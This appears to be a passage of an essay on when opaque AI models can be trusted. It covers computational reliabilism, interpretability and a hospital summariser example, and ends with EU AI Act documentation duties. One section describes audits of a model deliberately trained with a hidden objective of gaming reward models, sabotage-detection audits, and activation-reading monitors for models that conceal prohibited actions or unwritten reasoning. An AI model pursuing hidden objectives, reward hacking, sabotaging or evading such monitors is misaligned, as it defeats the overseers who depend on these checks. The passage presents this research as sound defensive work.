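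Another problem with his definition is that it requires people to have specified, coded and maintained the system in line with the indicators. Taken literally, this means the copy of a model that appeared by chance on a faulty disk is unreliable, even though it gives the same answers as the trained copy. It makes more sense to treat the indicators, like a past record, as evidence of reliability.

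Durán accepts that his indicators come in degrees, can conflict and may lose their value over time, and he doesn't offer a method for weighing them. He also thinks a system may be reliable in only one setting. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had been successful in the US, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. That disagreement would be a good reason for a hospital in either country not to rely on the American record, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

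### The person who reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it leaves out the user. They discuss a rescue robot that labels what its camera sees, for example as "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but the developer's way of forming beliefs from it is more reliable.

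A small calculation shows how much this could matter in a hospital. Suppose a summariser is right 95% of the time, and the doctors who use it notice 60% of its errors and never reject a correct summary. They will then accept a wrong summary in

$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.02$$

or 2% of cases. If another group of doctors notices only 10% of the errors, the figure rises to 4.5%. The model's own reliability, $R$, is 95% in both groups, so a hospital that tests only the model will miss the difference.

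Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. A summariser good enough for booking follow-up appointments might not be good enough for setting drug doses. They point out that most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves and need independent bodies to certify it. They doubt that such outside evidence can replace explanations in every sensitive use.

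### Why a good record might not be enough

Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that statistics alone can't establish any model's reliability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, however large, and those models make conflicting predictions. Scientists therefore have to rely on assumptions to estimate a model's errors, and they need to be able to examine those assumptions.

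Assumptions are manageable in traditional science because a theory usually has few of them, and scientists have used the same ones successfully in many fields. But researchers haven't found simple rules that make a neural network's outputs independent of details such as the initial weights. A full statement of its assumptions would therefore have to include an enormous list of numbers, and perhaps the training data too. Scorzato measures a model's "epistemic complexity" by the length of the shortest statement of its assumptions that connects them to things people can measure. He treats interpretability as the inverse of this complexity and as a precondition for plausibly assessing reliability.

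For Scorzato, interpreting a model requires a short description of what determines its output, but doesn't require following every internal step. Even the best physicists couldn't reproduce the output of a large simulation without a computer, but they can write down the few equations that determine it. By this standard, a diagram of every circuit in a language model would make the model interpretable only if it led to a much shorter description.

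The best reply is that a random test requires surprisingly few assumptions. Suppose the hospital tests its summariser on 500 randomly chosen notes and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the probability of this result is

$$(1-e)^{500}$$

which is below 5% whenever $e$ is above about 0.6%. The hospital therefore has good evidence that the error rate is lower than that. The calculation works for any model, however complicated, and the hospital doesn't need to know anything about the weights. It does have to assume that the doctors marked the summaries correctly and that future notes will resemble the ones it tested.

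Scorzato's strongest point concerns that last assumption. The developer of a traditional model can usually state in measurable terms where it applies. A dosing formula might be valid for adults who weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms, so a doctor knows not to use it for a child. Nobody can give a similar range for a summariser, because nobody knows exactly which features of the notes it uses. The hospital can learn from a good test result that the model works on notes like those in the test, but not which differences matter.

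Scorzato acknowledges that traditional science has no absolute guarantee either. Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before physicists found that they don't always hold. He also sets aside uses in which somebody checks each output independently, since reliability then depends on the check. A hospital could have its doctors reread all the notes as such a check, but the hospital would then save little time.

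### Telescopes, simulations and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also denies that a past record is enough to justify trust. He calls an argument from past success alone "brute inductive". The record of neural networks in general is little help, he argues, because nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train one. A particular model's test score is more relevant, but D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores can behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are also common enough that new kinds will keep turning up, however many the test included.

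Duede then asks whether scientists could trust neural networks for the same reasons that they trust instruments or experts. They trust a Geiger counter because radiation physically causes the charge it detects. This kind of trust doesn't require understanding. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone could fully explain how lenses worked, since a lens bends light the same way whether or not people know why. Scientists trust a simulation because they know which mathematical principles it uses and when those principles apply. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can check the proof.

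According to Duede, none of these reasons applies to neural networks. A network's output doesn't depend on a direct physical link to the thing it describes, nobody knows the general principles it has learned, and nobody can check its reasons, if it has any. He still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting neural networks, but for a new kind of reason. He hopes researchers will supply some of these reasons by experimenting on networks, although he found the available methods fragile.

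The comparison with telescopes seems closer than Duede allows. On a fixed execution stack, a model's weights determine its output probabilities as steadily as a lens bends light. The more important difference is how much we can infer from a few tests. If a mercury thermometer is right at 10 and 20 degrees, it is almost certainly right at 15, because mercury expands smoothly. But a summariser that handles two notes correctly may fail on a third that looks like a mixture of them. Similarly, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier may then give it the wrong label with more than 99% confidence.

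Durán could reply to Duede that his own indicators include more than past successes. If experts chose the training data carefully and the outputs fit well-tested theories, there is some reason to expect the success to continue. Alvarado (2024) objects in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Some of Durán's indicators, such as the choice of architecture and the way a program handles errors, support this objection.

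The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Schmidt and Blatt, who build on Durán's theory, accept that an assessor needs some basic knowledge of a system's inner workings. Scorzato and Duede don't deny that test results are evidence. The two sides mainly disagree about how much we have to understand before extending those results to new cases.

### Two models with the same outputs

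In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a model need not work in much the same way as the thing it predicts, even if the model is perfectly accurate and we have a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Researchers test accuracy by comparing the model's outputs with what happens in the world, and they test an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how the world produces those outcomes.

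Oh and Jin build up to this conclusion with three cases. In the simplest, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the small markers that label the left or right side of the image. The images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources, so the markers happened to help predict infection. Swapping markers between images changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer helped predict infection, the networks lost about half their performance.

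A misleading clue is harder to detect when it works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, and one model detects the disease while another detects the position. The two models will give the same answers at every hospital that tests them, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. A single sick patient lying in the position of a healthy one would distinguish them, but no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create or find a revealing case, perhaps by editing an image or locating a ward that puts every patient in the same position. Either approach requires medical knowledge that isn't in the test results.

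Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two models that give the right output for every possible input, though only one works internally as the phenomenon does. For example, one program might predict tides by calculating the pull of the moon and sun on the water in a bay, while another adds together a set of waves fitted to old measurements. If they agree for every date, we can't tell from their predictions which one works as the sea does. Nor can we tell from an accurate description of either program's code, unless we already know some physics.

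These two programs are equally reliable because they have the same mapping from inputs to outputs. A model therefore doesn't have to resemble what it predicts to be reliable. Oh and Jin accept this, and say that accurate tracking is enough to justify belief in a prediction. But they object when scientists use a model's internal structure as evidence of how a disease or an economy works.

The example doesn't support the idea that two models that have agreed so far will keep agreeing. Oh and Jin stipulate that the models agree on every input, which no test can establish for a language model. A hospital comparing two summarisers is in the same position as someone comparing the two X-ray models. The summarisers may have agreed on all 500 test cases and still disagree when the hospital changes how its staff write notes.

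Internal structure can also matter when the world changes and somebody has to repair the model. If engineers build a dam across the bay, both tide programs will be equally wrong about the new tides. But a programmer could add the dam to the program that calculates the movement of the water, whereas the other program would need new measurements.

### Audits for hidden objectives

AI developers have tested how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective to study audits, as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* explains. The model tried to give answers that would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when users wouldn't want those answers. For example, it had learned that these programs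 favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and training data discovered it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders to examine activations.

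The exercise suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps, but four teams are a small sample. It also can't show which of the two helped more, because every team that had one also had the other. This matters to a hospital, since a supplier may release a model's weights but keep its training data secret.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch. In March, the company released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, which researchers can use to compare how well different auditing methods work. In April, it described introspection adapters, which train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. The same adapter worked on models that had been fine-tuned in very different ways. An auditor would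 still want to check those reports, because they may be wrong.

In all these audits, the auditors were looking for behaviour that researchers had deliberately put in the model, so the researchers could tell whether an auditor had succeeded. The methods may work less well on behaviour that arises by accident.

An audit that finds nothing is useful evidence only if we know how often such audits succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find one 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

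$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9} \approx 2.7\%$$

If the audit finds only 20% of hidden objectives, the chance is still 8.2%. Researchers can estimate the audit's success rate only by testing it on models whose behaviour they already know, so trust in an inspection method also depends partly on its past results.

### Translating activations into text

Audits happen before or between releases, while production monitors check a model as people use it. Many monitors read only a model's replies and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic also wants to read activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning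 is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In a December 2026 update, Lindsey describes a large change in his team's goals. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

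Translating activations into text has been more successful. Older tools such as sparse autoencoders produce results that a trained researcher has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in ordinary words. The tool rebuilds activations from text instead of the dictionary entries that a sparse autoencoder uses.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To build it, researchers measure how small changes in activations affect later activations, then average the results over many tokens. Very noisy measurements from some tokens distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning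 better than the original did. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of the country where a certain river ends, a good lens should show the country even if the model writes only the capital. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their output can include fabricated claims, so Anthropic gave them little weight in its investigation of Mythos 5.

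These monitors look mainly for misconduct, such as a model concealing a prohibited action. A hospital might one day use a similar tool to find summaries that omit a contradiction the model had detected in the notes. But like correctness probes, the tool wouldn't reveal that a laboratory machine had given a wrong result.

This work fits Duede's suggestion that researchers might justify trust in neural networks by experimenting on them. It also depends on the kind of evidence Durán recommends, because developers have to learn from known cases how often a monitor is right. But it is far from providing the short list of assumptions that Scorzato wants.

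### Checks for each part of reliability

A hospital buying a summariser can ask what evidence it has about each part of the formula for reliability, $R(w,s,D,t)$, without first settling the philosophical dispute. Regulators have begun to require suppliers to provide some of this evidence. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare detailed technical documentation before selling them. High-risk systems include some medical devices and programs that screen job applicants.

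The table pairs each part of the formula with checks a hospital could make and with related items in the EU documentation. The last row covers training history, which is evidence about untested inputs but isn't part of the formula.

| Part of reliability | Useful checks | Related EU documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture ($w$) | Compare the file's hash with the published one; repeat the tests after any further training | The system's version, general logic and main design choices |
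| Execution stack ($s$) | Test the exact hardware, software and settings in use; compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy | The intended hardware and the relevant software versions |
| Inputs ($D$) | Test a random sample of local notes; count errors separately for each ward; watch for changes | The intended purpose, the test data, and accuracy for particular groups of people |
| Facts ($t$) | Compare outputs with patients' true condition and current guidelines; repeat when guidelines change | A plan for monitoring the system after sale |
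| Training history | Ask for provenance records; test for known faults of parent and teacher models | Training methods, and where the data came from |

Provenance records, which document where a model and its training data came from, are most useful for deciding what to test next. For example, if they show that nearly all the training notes used milligrams, the hospital can write test notes that use other units.

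The EU documentation must also give the reasons for the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. This resembles a training story, although the law doesn't require the provider to show that the model works internally as intended, list its circuits, or prove its accuracy. Much of what the law does require, such as signed test reports and a description of how the provider chose its data, is closer to Durán's indicators than to a full explanation of the model.

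None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A note summariser might fall outside both groups, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

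Even when the EU duties apply, the hospital won't automatically see the full documentation. The provider must keep it available to regulators for ten years, but gives its customers shorter instructions. These must state the system's accuracy and describe known circumstances that could reduce it. They might not mention that the provider trained the summariser on another model's outputs, so a hospital that wants to test for that model's faults should ask about this before signing a contract.
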